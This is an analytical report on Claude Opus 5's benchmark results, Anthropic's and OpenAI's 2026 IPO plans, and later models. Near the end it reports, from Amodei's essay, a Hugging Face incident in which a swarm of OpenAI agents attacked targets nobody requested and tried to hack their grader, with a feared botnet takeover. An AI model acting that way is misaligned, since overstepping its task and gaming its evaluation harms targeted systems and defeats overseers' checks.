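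Sol's documents scored 1,666 for presentation and Opus 5's scored 1,628, which means that judges would choose Sol's layout about 55% of the time. Opus 5 was also slow, averaging over 36 minutes per task at max effort, one and a half times as long as Opus 4.8.

AutomationBench tests more routine office work. Zapier, which sells software for connecting business apps, built it from patterns in its customers' work. A model receives one instruction and has to find the right functions across 47 simulated apps, follow company policy and ignore planted distractions. It passes only if every required change is correct.

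On the private tasks behind Zapier's leaderboard, Opus 5 passed 26.0%, Sol 18.1% and Fable 5 17.4%. At medium effort, Opus 5 passed 24% at 89 cents per attempt, or about $3.70 per success. Anthropic advertised a pass rate about 1.5 times that of the next-best model at the same cost. Without accounting for cost, Opus 5's top score was 1.4 times Sol's. The lead is large, but a business that gave Opus 5 these tasks without supervision could expect it to fail about three in four.

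DeepLearning.AI's article on the launch swapped the descriptions of two tests. It called AutomationBench a successor to Terminal-Bench, and it said that Terminal-Bench 3.0, apparently its name for Frontier-Bench, tests business workflows. AutomationBench is the business test, according to Artificial Analysis, and Frontier-Bench is the successor to Terminal-Bench, according to Anthropic's system card.

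A legal test shows how much a result can depend on who chooses the problems. Harvey, which makes AI software for lawyers, publishes a benchmark in which a piece of work passes only if it meets every item on a list, typically 56 items long. Anthropic ran Opus 5 on 1,235 of the public problems and got a pass rate of 23.6%. Harvey ran it on problems it had kept private and got 11.7%. The model met about 94% of the individual items in both cases, so most of its work was nearly right.

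### Frontier-Bench, OSWorld and the chart error

Anthropic published its own comparison of the models at launch. It took competitors' figures from their developers or from public leaderboards, so the results in some rows come from different testers.

| Test | Opus 5 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier-Bench, run by Harbor | 43.3% | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| Frontier-Bench, run by Anthropic | 44.4% | 33.7% | 37.5% |
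| OSWorld 2.0 | 70.6% | 66.1% | 62.6% |
| FrontierCode | 53.4% | 53.5% | 47.5% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 79.2% | 80.0% | 64.6% |
| DeepSWE | 68.8% | 69.7% | 72.7% |

Frontier-Bench has 74 tasks in areas such as physics simulation, computational biology and formal proofs. Anthropic's launch announcement used scores from its own run, which had the same harness for every model. Harbor, an outside evaluator, ran Sol with OpenAI's Codex and got a lower score for Sol than Anthropic did. Opus 5 more than doubled Opus 4.8's score in both runs, as Anthropic claimed.

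With only 74 tasks, each score has a margin of error of very roughly ten points either way. The margin is narrower when comparing two models, because they attempt the same tasks, but a lead of seven to nine points over Sol is still only moderately strong evidence of a real difference. Repeating the test doesn't solve this, since another run uses the same 74 tasks.

The fallback rule in Anthropic's run lowered Fable 5's score. Fable 5's safety classifiers intervened in 26% of attempts and passed those requests to Opus 4.8. Opus 5's classifiers intervened in 4%, and Sol triggered no interventions. If Fable 5 did no better than Opus 4.8's 18.7% when the classifiers intervened, it would have scored about 39% on the other attempts, and fallback would account for about half of its 11-point gap with Opus 5. This estimate is crude because the flagged tasks may have been unusually hard or easy. Customers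 get the fallback too, though, so the lower score is a fair guide to what they were buying.

Anthropic reports that Opus 5 beat Fable 5's best result on OSWorld 2.0, the computer-use test, at just over a third of the cost, and that it scored eight points higher than Sol. Anthropic ran the Claude models itself, with Opus 4.8 grading some tasks, but took Sol's score from OpenAI, so the saving over Fable 5 is better supported than the lead over Sol.

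Sol was ahead on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Another comparison in September put Opus 5 at about 74%, so that ranking may depend on the set-up. Sol also scored slightly higher on HealthBench Professional, a test of clinical work, with 60.5% to Opus 5's 59.8%. Opus 5 had 73.4% before deductions for long answers. Anthropic's table doesn't include Agents' Last Exam, on which OpenAI had reported a clear lead for Sol over Fable 5.

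In the first version of the table, Anthropic printed Opus 5's 53.4% on FrontierCode in bold as the best score, although Fable 5 had scored 53.5%. Readers noticed, and Anthropic replaced the image, according to iFeng's *刚刚，Claude Opus 5 发布，半价追平 Fable 5* (2026). The mistake favored one Anthropic model over another and did not deny OpenAI the top score. A difference of a tenth of a point on 150 tasks is meaningless, but it was still a careless error in a table that customers were using to choose between the two Anthropic models.

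### ARC-AGI-3 and the dispute over Sol's score

The most spectacular result was on ARC-AGI-3, where Opus 5 scored 30.2% and Sol 7.8%. Opus 4.8 had managed only 1.5%.

The test consists of turn-based games with no instructions and no stated goal. A model has to work out by experiment what its actions do, guess what counts as winning and apply what it has learned to harder levels. The score depends on how many actions the model takes compared with people. In one game, which involves moving pieces by reflection, Opus 5 worked out an equation for the reflections by the second level and extended it to two dimensions by the eighth. It finished the game in 294 actions with a perfect score. ARC Prize counted five public games that no model had beaten before Opus 5.

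Opus 5 ran at high effort and Sol at max, its top setting, so the difference in settings is unlikely to have held Sol back. Opus 5 usually costs more to run than Sol, but on these games it cost less, at $20,700 compared with $25,100.

Anthropic said in its announcement that Opus 5 scored three times as high as the next-best model, but in its system card, published the same day, it said roughly four times the previous best. Dividing 30.16 by 7.78 gives 3.9, so the system card is right. Anthropic doesn't explain the lower figure.

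The most likely cause is a wording error. The difference between Opus 5's score and Sol's is 2.9 times Sol's score, which someone could easily round and rewrite as "three times as high". The choice of runner-up affects the comparison more. ARC Prize puts "Fable-class" models at around 20%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. That would make Opus 5's score only about one and a half times the next best. Anthropic's table has no ARC-AGI-3 score for Fable 5.

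OpenAI objected that the official test setup had lowered Sol's score. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each action and cut off the oldest part of a long game, so Sol repeatedly lost what it had learned. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* describes a run that kept the reasoning and summarised older material, as ChatGPT and Codex do. In that run, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and used about a sixth as many output tokens.

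That shows that 7.8% was a poor measure of what Sol could do, but it doesn't prove that Sol was better, because Opus 5's 30.2% comes from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, largely accepted the criticism of the 7.8% score. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he rules out harnesses built for the benchmark but allows general settings that any API customer can use, if testers report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from two harnesses, one of which preserves a model's reasoning.

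It is also unclear how general Opus 5's improvement was. Anthropic developed the model after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so it could have trained the model on similar puzzles without seeing the real ones. Guanghan Ning tested Opus 5 on Witness, his private set of puzzle games, where it scored 43.4, statistically tied with Fable 5 and Kimi K3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Greg Kamradt, one of the researchers behind ARC-AGI-3, replied that one bad game could be an isolated failure. Ning agreed that Opus 5 had improved more broadly, but by much less than its ARC-AGI-3 gain.

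### Weaker recall and more guessing

Opus 5 recalled fewer facts than Fable 5 on AA-Omniscience, an Artificial Analysis test in which models answer questions on many subjects without looking anything up. Artificial Analysis had expected this because Fable 5 belongs to a larger class of model, and larger models generally retain more information from their training data.

Opus 5's accuracy was seven percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's, but its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%. The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly. Opus 5 gave a wrong answer to half of those instead of admitting that it didn't know.

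Invented answers may not bother a programmer much, since code that relies on an invented function usually fails when it runs, but someone who asks for the date of a court ruling gets no such warning. Giving the model a search tool should help, but Fable 5 was the safer choice for questions answered from memory.

On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, Opus 5 matched Fable 5 but still scored below Sol and even the cheaper Terra.

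### Early users

Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, had access to Opus 5 before the launch and found that it matched or beat Fable-class models on short tasks, iFeng reports. On long, complicated tasks, it attempted less and produced less complete work. He still replaced Opus 4.8 with it for his own work. His main complaint was its dense phrasing, which had carried over from Fable 5.

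Mollick's view fits Anthropic's advice to keep Fable 5 for the longest projects, but Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, which tests that sort of work. The benchmark sets each task separately and specifies which files to deliver, so it may not reward a model for attempting more than it was asked to do. METR's time horizons cannot be used to compare Opus 5 with Sol, because METR had no reliable figure for Sol.

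The customers quoted in Anthropic's announcement were enthusiastic about Opus 5, but Cursor placed it just under Fable 5, and most of the others compared it with older Opus models rather than Sol. One finance customer reported that it took a third fewer turns and 60% less time than Opus 4.8, while Artificial Analysis measured nearly twice as many turns on its office projects. The customer averaged its results across effort settings and Artificial Analysis used the max setting, which probably explains much of the difference. A business could only learn which result applied to it by running its own jobs and checking the cost.

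Simon Willison ran his usual joke test on launch day, asking for a drawing of a pelican riding a bicycle. The bicycle in the first drawing had no wheels, and the one in the second was better.

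## May to September 2026: Anthropic prepares to list and OpenAI waits

Anthropic raised $65 billion privately on 28 May and submitted its draft registration statement on 1 June. OpenAI announced its own draft a week later, but before the end of June the New York Times reported that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to list. By the time Anthropic released Opus 5, bankers had been arranging meetings between its executives and potential investors for at least nine days.

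### The May funding round and the confidential draft

Anthropic (2026) called the May round its Series H and put the company's value at $965 billion "post-money", which includes the new investment. The investors therefore valued Anthropic at $900 billion before adding their $65 billion, and got a little under 7% of the company in return. The investment firms Altimeter, Dragoneer, Greenoaks and Sequoia led the round. Large cloud companies had already committed $15 billion of the total, including $5 billion from Amazon, so about $50 billion was newly promised.

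Investors had valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February (Quartz, 2026), so its valuation had grown to about two and a half times that in three months. It had also passed OpenAI, which raised $122 billion in March at a valuation of $852 billion. The main justification was growth. Anthropic announced that its run rate, which projects a full year's revenue from a shorter recent period, had crossed $47 billion in May, and the new valuation was about 20 times that figure.

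Anthropic planned to spend the money on safety research, computing power and products. It had just agreed to take up to five gigawatts of computing capacity from Amazon and another five from Google and the chip designer Broadcom, and to use SpaceX's data centres. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix also joined the round. Some of the investors' money will presumably come back to them as payment for chips and computing, so their investment is a slightly weaker endorsement than it looks.

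The draft followed four days later. In its short notice, Anthropic confirmed only that it was proposing to sell common stock and that the offering would depend on market conditions "and other factors". It named no bank, amount or date.

Bloomberg reported in March, in *Claude AI Maker Anthropic Considers IPO as Soon as October* (2026), that the company might list in October, although its talks with banks were then at an early stage. On the day of the filing, Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) gave the timing as "as soon as this fall". By 10 June, reports had settled on an October listing that would raise more than $60 billion at a valuation of about $1 trillion, according to Mawson (2026), in *Anthropic races ahead of OpenAI to listing line*. The press had therefore been reporting a possible October listing for almost four months before Opus 5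 came out, and for more than two months before Fable 5.

### Investor meetings in July and August

News came out on 15 July that Goldman Sachs, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase were arranging for Anthropic's executives to meet prospective investors over the following weeks. The banks wanted to gauge demand before a roadshow, and October was still the target for the listing. LongPort's *Anthropic Races Toward IPO, Potentially Listing as Early as October* credits Bloomberg with the story, and Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is lining up investor meetings ahead of a potential fall IPO*, credits CNBC.

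NeuronFeed summarised one version of the story, which came from a single person familiar with the plans. A banker or an invited investor would know for certain that the meetings were happening, but nobody could know the listing date, because the SEC's review or a fall in the markets could delay it. Anthropic's spokesperson didn't comment, but a company in its quiet period normally stays silent whether a report is right or wrong.

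Two short second-hand summaries from August describe what the investors heard. According to *Anthropic reportedly targets IPO as early as September amid investor discussions*, the company was answering worries about cheap Chinese models and regulation. Both worries were fresh, as the government had taken Fable 5 off the market in June and Moonshot had launched Kimi K3 the day after the meetings became public. *Anthropic CFO Leads Initial Investor Meetings Ahead of Potential IPO* (2026), dated 13 August, reports that chief financial officer Krishna Rao led the early meetings and discussed Anthropic's models and market position, but not valuation or specific financial details.

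Bloomberg later reported the same about Rao and the missing valuation, so those details are reasonably reliable. The summary is the only source for the claim about the models. If it is right, Opus 5 very likely came up, since it was the company's newest model.

*Anthropic revenue surges to over $11.5 billion in second quarter* (Lipschultz and Metz, 2026), a Bloomberg story that Fortune also carried, gave the first firm figures on 15 August. It cited documents containing preliminary results that Anthropic had given prospective investors. Second-quarter revenue was more than $11.5 billion, compared with $4.73 billion in the first quarter and $787 million a year earlier. These disclosures are hard to reconcile with the summary from two days before, in which Rao avoided financial specifics, unless Anthropic gave out the figures separately or to a later group. Documents are better evidence than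 an unnamed person's memory, though a company writes such documents to sell shares. Anthropic declined to comment.

About a week later, a Bloomberg story published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Anthropic expects to match SpaceX’s record IPO size or top it* (2026), reported that Anthropic expected its offering to be at least as large as SpaceX's. SpaceX's June IPO had raised $75 billion, the most ever at the time, and the total reached $86.2 billion after its banks used their option to sell extra shares. Anthropic might file publicly by the end of August. It was also about to finalise a credit line of more than $10 billion, and other banks might join the original three.

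The same story reported that Anthropic was considering super-voting shares, which carry more votes each than ordinary shares, to protect its founders' control. The Information had reported the plan first. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2% of the company, so without such an arrangement he would have very little say in a shareholder vote.

By September the reported valuation had doubled. In *Anthropic, OpenAI IPO paths diverge as firms sound alarm bells for civilization*, Randall (2026) cited a Business Insider report that Anthropic had chosen the Nasdaq and was considering raising up to $100 billion at a valuation of around $2 trillion. The chipmaker Nvidia might invest as much as $10 billion. The sources described these talks as preliminary. The $2 trillion valuation could only have been an ambition, since no investor had yet placed an order.

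The unnamed sources were right about the banks and the size, but too optimistic about the dates and the valuation. Anthropic (2026) reported in November that the IPO had raised about $93.5 billion, with Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley leading and JPMorgan among the other banks. The public filing came almost two months later than Bloomberg's sources had expected. Their mistake about the dates is unsurprising, because Anthropic had much less control over the timing than over which banks it chose and roughly how much it asked for.

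### From "fall 2026" to "not 2026"

OpenAI's first reported plan was also to list in 2027. Reuters reported in October 2025 that chief financial officer Sarah Friar was aiming for a 2027 listing and that the company might file in late 2026 (Fortune, 2025). In December, chief executive Sam Altman said on a podcast that he was "0%" excited about running a public company and didn't know whether OpenAI would list in 2026 (Fortune, 2025).

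OpenAI then hired bankers and lawyers and aimed to list in the third or fourth quarter of 2026, according to The Decoder. By May, Altman reportedly wanted to list in the fourth quarter, while Friar, the finance chief, wanted to wait until 2027. International Business Times UK's *OpenAI IPO Delay To 2027?* attributes this account to Gizmodo, and neither executive confirmed it. If it is accurate, the later delay returned OpenAI to Friar's original timetable.

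OpenAI announced its confidential draft on 8 June. In its statement, it sounded much less eager to list than most reports of a race with Anthropic suggested. Axios' *OpenAI files paperwork for an IPO* (2026) quotes the company as saying that it hadn't decided on timing and that "it may be a while". OpenAI was also working on a tender offer, which lets employees and other shareholders sell some of their shares while the company stays private. This removes one of the usual pressures to list, because staff at a private company can't otherwise sell their shares easily.

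The New York Times seems to have been the first to report, in late June, that OpenAI was leaning towards delaying its listing. It cited three people involved in the discussions. Shares in SoftBank, the Japanese investor that had committed about $65 billion to OpenAI, fell by more than 12% on Friday 26 June. OpenAI announced the limited preview of GPT-5.6 the same day.

After the filing, Altman told staff on Slack that he expected OpenAI to go public "within the next year", according to Developments Today's *OpenAI's IPO Timeline Shifts*. That could mean late 2026 or the first half of 2027. The July stories about Anthropic's investor meetings already described OpenAI's move to 2027 as a fact. In August, Friar told an all-staff meeting that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if its growth held up, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).

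Altman publicly ruled out a 2026 listing in an interview with Fortune on 11 September. He said that "given everything happening with safety", it would be "an ill-advised moment to go public", and that OpenAI felt no pressure to do so. Asked whether the date was now 2027, he answered, "I would say not 2026." He did not commit to 2027, though most headlines blurred the difference. *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* (Estrada, 2026) identified the interview as the first on-the-record confirmation that OpenAI would not list in 2026.

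On 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told a Wall Street Journal conference that the company expected to be ready for an IPO in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). By 1 December, the expected date was the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*).

### The two companies' accounts in August

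Neither company had published audited accounts by August, so any comparison has to mix official announcements with leaks.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Latest valuation | $965 billion (May) | $852 billion (March) |
| Raised in that round | $65 billion | $122 billion |
| Run rate | $65 billion at the end of July | Over $40 billion |
| Revenue for a fixed period | Over $11.5 billion, April to June | About $2 billion a month, early 2026 |
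| Profit or loss | Net loss of almost $42 billion in 2025; positive adjusted operating income in the second quarter | Heavy and widening losses |

The companies themselves announced the valuations, the sums raised and OpenAI's monthly revenue. Anthropic's quarterly figures and its 2025 loss come from documents that Bloomberg saw, and Bloomberg also reported both run rates.

A run rate is a projection of annual revenue, not money a company has earned. Anthropic's run rate at the end of July was $65 billion, while four times its second-quarter revenue is $46 billion. The July figure is higher because it leaves out the slower months before it. The method works for a company that keeps growing, but it overstates the annual revenue of one that has just had an unusually good month.

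Lipschultz and Metz also warn that the two companies may not calculate their run rates in the same way. They could differ, for example, in how they count sales through cloud providers. If a customer pays $100 to use Claude through Amazon's cloud and Amazon keeps $20, Anthropic could report $100 of revenue and treat the $20 as a cost, or it could report only $80. All three of the largest cloud services sell Claude, so the choice could change Anthropic's total by billions of dollars. It is unlikely to reverse the order of the two companies, though, because it would have to remove more than a third of Anthropic's revenue to bring the total down to $40 billion.

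Anthropic's two profit figures are compatible because they measure different things. Adjusted operating income leaves out costs that management considers unusual or that involve no cash, often including shares given to staff, while net loss includes all costs. Anthropic's net loss had grown about fivefold from $8.3 billion in 2024, to more than four times its run rate of about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A loss that size probably includes large accounting charges as well as spending on computing. Investors who read in August about a profitable quarter still had good reason to ask which costs the adjusted figure excluded.

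At August's run rates, Anthropic's last valuation was about 15 times its annualised revenue and OpenAI's was about 21 times. OpenAI therefore needed more growth to justify its valuation. It would also have been selling shares in the same few months as a rival with more revenue, faster growth over the past year and, arguably, a profit.

### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI gave two public reasons for waiting. In June it said there were "things we want to do that are likely easier as a private company", and in September Altman cited safety. The other explanations come from unnamed people or from analysts working with outside information.

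Altman's safety argument has some support from before September. In his Slack message he reportedly linked the timing to caution about self-improving AI, which might quickly change the technology and the world. *Sam Altman says OpenAI is slowing down* (ThePrint, 2026) reports that he told TIME in late August that OpenAI was slowing down and had made "some missteps". The week of the Fortune interview was also a bad time to sell AI shares. Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon had just resigned, publicly warning that AI was dangerous, and the following Monday AI-related stocks fell after Amodei published an essay calling for slower development.

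But safety can't explain when OpenAI decided to wait. Eleven weeks before the interview, The New York Times reported that the company was leaning towards a delay, and three weeks before it, Friar gave 2027 as the date. Anthropic was at the centre of the same public alarm, and its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down, yet it kept preparing to list on the Nasdaq. Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*, took the safety fears seriously but wondered whether it was easier to talk about an apocalyptic future than about present concerns. Altman's remark may also have been convenient, because it explained a delay without mentioning revenue or losses.

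In June, OpenAI's advisers cited market conditions as the reason for waiting, pointing to volatile technology shares and the poor trading in SpaceX's shares after its record offering. Morningstar's *What Happens if OpenAI Delays Its IPO to 2027?* also attributes the rethink to worries about the stock market, along with the company's growing losses. But Anthropic faced the same market and could choose from many of the same advisers, which weakens the market explanation. New listings worldwide had raised $256.4 billion by mid-August, the most in any year since 2021, so investors were still buying.

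When investors are nervous, a company holding out for a particular price has more to lose. Altman was reportedly pushing for a valuation of $1 trillion, 17% above what private investors had paid in March. If OpenAI had listed in a weak month at less than $852 billion, everyone who bought in March would have had a loss on paper. Anthropic's valuation could have fallen much further before its investors faced a loss, if the talk of $2 trillion was close to right.

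Analysts first attributed OpenAI's wait to its revenue. In May, before OpenAI had filed, Morningstar's *OpenAI missed multiple revenue targets* predicted a listing in mid-to-late 2027. OpenAI had missed several monthly targets after losing coding and business customers to Anthropic, and Morningstar thought public investors would want several more quarters of steady results. The prediction has held up well so far. The Decoder's account of the June delay also mentions heavy losses and stalled user numbers for ChatGPT.

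By late summer this explanation was weaker. Friar told a Goldman Sachs conference on 8 September that OpenAI's run rate had risen 20% from June to July, and its revenue from businesses 32%. Anthropic's run rate rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion at the end of July, or between 11% and 18% a month depending on when in May it started. OpenAI was therefore probably growing faster than Anthropic in the month it released GPT-5.6, though from a smaller base and on one month's evidence. Slow growth may well have persuaded OpenAI to put off the listing in June, but it was no longer much of a reason to stay private in September. If OpenAI wanted to show investors several good quarters, however, it still had reason to wait, because the first had only just begun.

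The need for cash should have pushed both companies towards the stock market. Anthropic agreed to $517 billion of computing commitments in the eleven months to August, according to a report in The Information that Randall cites. Quartz (2026) puts OpenAI's infrastructure commitment at roughly $600 billion to 2030, and Morningstar counts $1.15 trillion of obligations. These totals show that neither company could fund its commitments from current revenue, but not which was more stretched, because they cover different periods and probably different kinds of contract.

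OpenAI had time to wait in June because it had raised $122 billion only three months earlier, almost twice as much as Anthropic's May round, and expected to be able to raise more privately. SoftBank had less time because it had to repay a $40 billion bridge loan in March 2027. It had taken out this short-term loan to cover its OpenAI commitments. An early listing would have made SoftBank's OpenAI shares easier to sell or borrow against, which helps explain why SoftBank's own shareholders reacted so badly to the delay.

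Corporate structure is the weakest explanation for the delay. TMTPost's *OpenAI 倾向于等到 2027 年再上市* attributes the delay partly to OpenAI's still unusual structure. OpenAI had begun under the control of a nonprofit, and it was fighting a lawsuit from Elon Musk, one of its founders. But it had already become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated social purpose, so that it could list, and Anthropic is one too. Altman's reluctance is better documented than any legal obstacle, and Rogelberg (2026), in *Sam Altman was ‘0%’ excited to be a CEO*, observed in June that OpenAI was preparing to list anyway.

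Most of the evidence suggests that OpenAI waited because of price. It wanted a higher valuation than its June results could comfortably support, and it believed that private investors would give it time to improve its results. In September it was discussing a private round as an alternative to listing. According to *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation* (Dina, 2026), investors offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion, while OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. Either figure would have been a large rise from March.

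That belief proved too optimistic. On 1 December the Financial Times, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, reported that OpenAI had set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, had then cut its target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, and had secured about $11 billion. *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026) relays one financial adviser's complaint that no wealthy client had shown interest.

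*The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, an opinion piece in Fortune (Pejic, 2026), describes OpenAI as caught in a "down-round trap". A down round is a sale of shares at a lower valuation than the previous one, which leaves earlier buyers with a loss on paper. Each private round at a higher valuation lets OpenAI put off its listing a little longer, but also raises the valuation the listing will eventually have to beat.

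## From September 2026: newer models and a call to slow down

Opus 5 led the Intelligence Index for at most five and a half weeks before another Anthropic model, Claude Fable 5.1, overtook it. Fable 5.1 was in first place with 66 points by 1 September, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Fable 5.1 leads the AI index* (2026). That was three points more than Opus 5 had after the August revision. The two scores are probably comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) did not change the tests again until 4 September.

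Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5, even though Anthropic had cut its price for rereading stored text by 75%. At that day's figures, a task cost about $3.77, against $2.34 with Opus 5. Customers paid 60% more for the three extra points, so Opus 5 remained the sensible choice for a lot of work.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. A limited set of organisations got access first, followed by paying ChatGPT users and API customers over the next few days. It cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, twice the price of Opus 5. Willison pointed out that Fable 5 and 5.1 had the same price.

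OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the test with unfamiliar games. Opus 5 had scored 30.2% in July, a record that lasted less than six weeks. Test settings may account for part of the gap, since Sol's score had changed several times over with the settings used.

Astra also scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, where Sol had reached about 83% in July. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests how well models turn browser flaws into attacks. Mythos 5, which was far better than Opus 5 at that kind of work, had scored 78%.

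The gap on ordinary professional tasks was smaller. Astra scored 57 on version 5 of the Intelligence Index, released in late October. Opus 5 scored 51 on a harder version than July's. If that was also version 5, Astra led by six points.

### What Amodei asked for

On 12 September, nine days after Astra's launch, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer because it was doing more of the work of building the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable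 swarm, just as badly aligned, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

He proposed three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives an outside team, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. The team checks how the company trains its models as well as the finished products, and reports incidents.
- **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
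- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

Anthropic committed unconditionally only to the embedded evaluators, and it asked governments to require the same of its competitors. It didn't promise to slow down by itself. Coordination depends on the other companies, and Amodei wrote that some forms of it would need government support because they are legally difficult. He was presumably thinking of competition law, since rivals who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel.

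Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He wasn't asking anyone to stop training models. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about deception or loss of control. Researchers have plenty to study in today's models, and he believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

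Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported the proposal. Some of Amodei's staff were at least as worried as he was. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans in the next decade at more than 10%, according to Randall, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence.

In the essay, Amodei asked companies to improve capabilities more slowly, but news reports often described it as a call to release new capabilities more slowly. A company could follow his advice and still release a model it had already built, and Anthropic released one ten days later.

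### The Reuters report of 19 September

A week after the essay, Reuters reported that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its expected IPO to counter OpenAI's momentum since Astra's launch. The story, which The Straits Times published as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026), relied on three sources. Anthropic declined to comment.

This is the most direct link anyone has reported between an Anthropic launch and the listing, but it is weaker than the headline suggests. The sources gave Astra as the motive and the IPO as a factor in the timing. None is reported as saying that Anthropic wanted a new model to help sell its shares.

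The two motives were hard to separate because potential investors were watching the same competition. Some investors told Reuters that they were re-evaluating Anthropic's position as the leading supplier of AI to businesses. Astra accounted for about 13% of the corporate AI spending tracked by Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, and Claude Fable for about 8%. That comparison omits Opus, so it doesn't show which company was ahead. Spending through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, is better evidence. Its users had just spent more in a week on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

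Other investors weren't worried. They thought Anthropic had a large lead among businesses and that big companies take a long time to replace a supplier. They also expected a different laboratory to have the best model every few months.

The listing may also have given Anthropic a reason to hold back. Interest rates were rising and investors wanted profits sooner, so the company was debating how to balance the cost of new models against profitability. One source added that Anthropic was still evaluating the next model's safety as part of its decision.

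The report contains nothing about July. Its sources described a September debate about a rival model that OpenAI had released six weeks after Opus 5, so their account can't explain the date of the Opus 5 launch. It makes it slightly more plausible that Anthropic also thought about investors in July, but that is still a guess.

### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, three days after the Reuters story. It was very probably the model the sources had meant. Anthropic must have largely finished it before Amodei published his essay, since two outside groups, METR and Frontier Design, tested it before release.

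Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes a model about as good as Fable 5.1 at most jobs, with running costs 40% below those of its predecessor. Vonk (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5*, sets out the prices of all three, which are the first four rows here:

| Per million tokens | Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | $4.00 | $5.00 | $10.00 |
| Output | $20.00 | $25.00 | $50.00 |
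| Storing text for a short time | $5.00 | $6.25 | $12.50 |
| Rereading stored text | $0.20 | $0.50 | $0.25 |
| Example agent job (total) | $1.80 | $3.00 | $3.75 |

In the example, an agent reads 100,000 new tokens, rereads 3 million stored ones and writes 40,000. Storage charges are left out. Opus 5.5 is 40% cheaper than Opus 5 on that job even if it uses as many tokens, because rereading makes up half of Opus 5's bill and Anthropic cut the price of rereading by 60%. Someone who asks a single short question gets only the 20% cut in the main rates, plus any savings from the new model writing less.

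The advertised saving applies at the default effort setting. At max effort, Opus 5.5 cost more than Opus 5, according to Digital Matters' *Claude Opus 5.5* (2026).

Opus 5.5 entered the Intelligence Index in first place. *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) reported that the model largely beat Fable 5.1 in Anthropic's results, although Fable 5.1's main rates were two and a half times as high. In one of Anthropic's trials, Opus 5.5 had to make every page of a web app load faster and succeeded 39 times out of 40. Opus 5 made smaller improvements and also changed how the app behaved.

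Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI was more flattering than it should have been, because it used a model from OpenAI's previous generation. According to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Unveils Claude Opus 5.5, Says Delivers Performance Comparable To Fable 5.1* (2026), the company reported that Opus 5.5 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on a software benchmark at roughly a third of the cost. Franzen's price table already listed that model's successor, GPT-6 Sol, at $2 and $10 per million tokens, half the price of Opus 5.5.

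Opus 5.5 also brought back some restrictions Opus 5 had avoided. Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5* calls the model the first Opus to launch with safeguards similar to Fable 5.1's in cybersecurity, biology and protection against distillation. In the benchmark runs, Opus 5 completed the biology tasks that the new safeguards blocked. Biologists who had chosen Opus 5 because it answered their questions without falling back therefore had a reason not to upgrade. In cybersecurity, Anthropic kept Opus 5's policy but temporarily widened the safety margin, so programmers could expect more false alarms.

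Opus 5.5 got the best score yet on Anthropic's behavioural audit. However, its system card reports that when Anthropic tested the models as agents without the extra safeguards it uses in production, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests least often, though it helped with legitimate security work more often than any of the others.

### Whether a listing makes a laboratory release sooner

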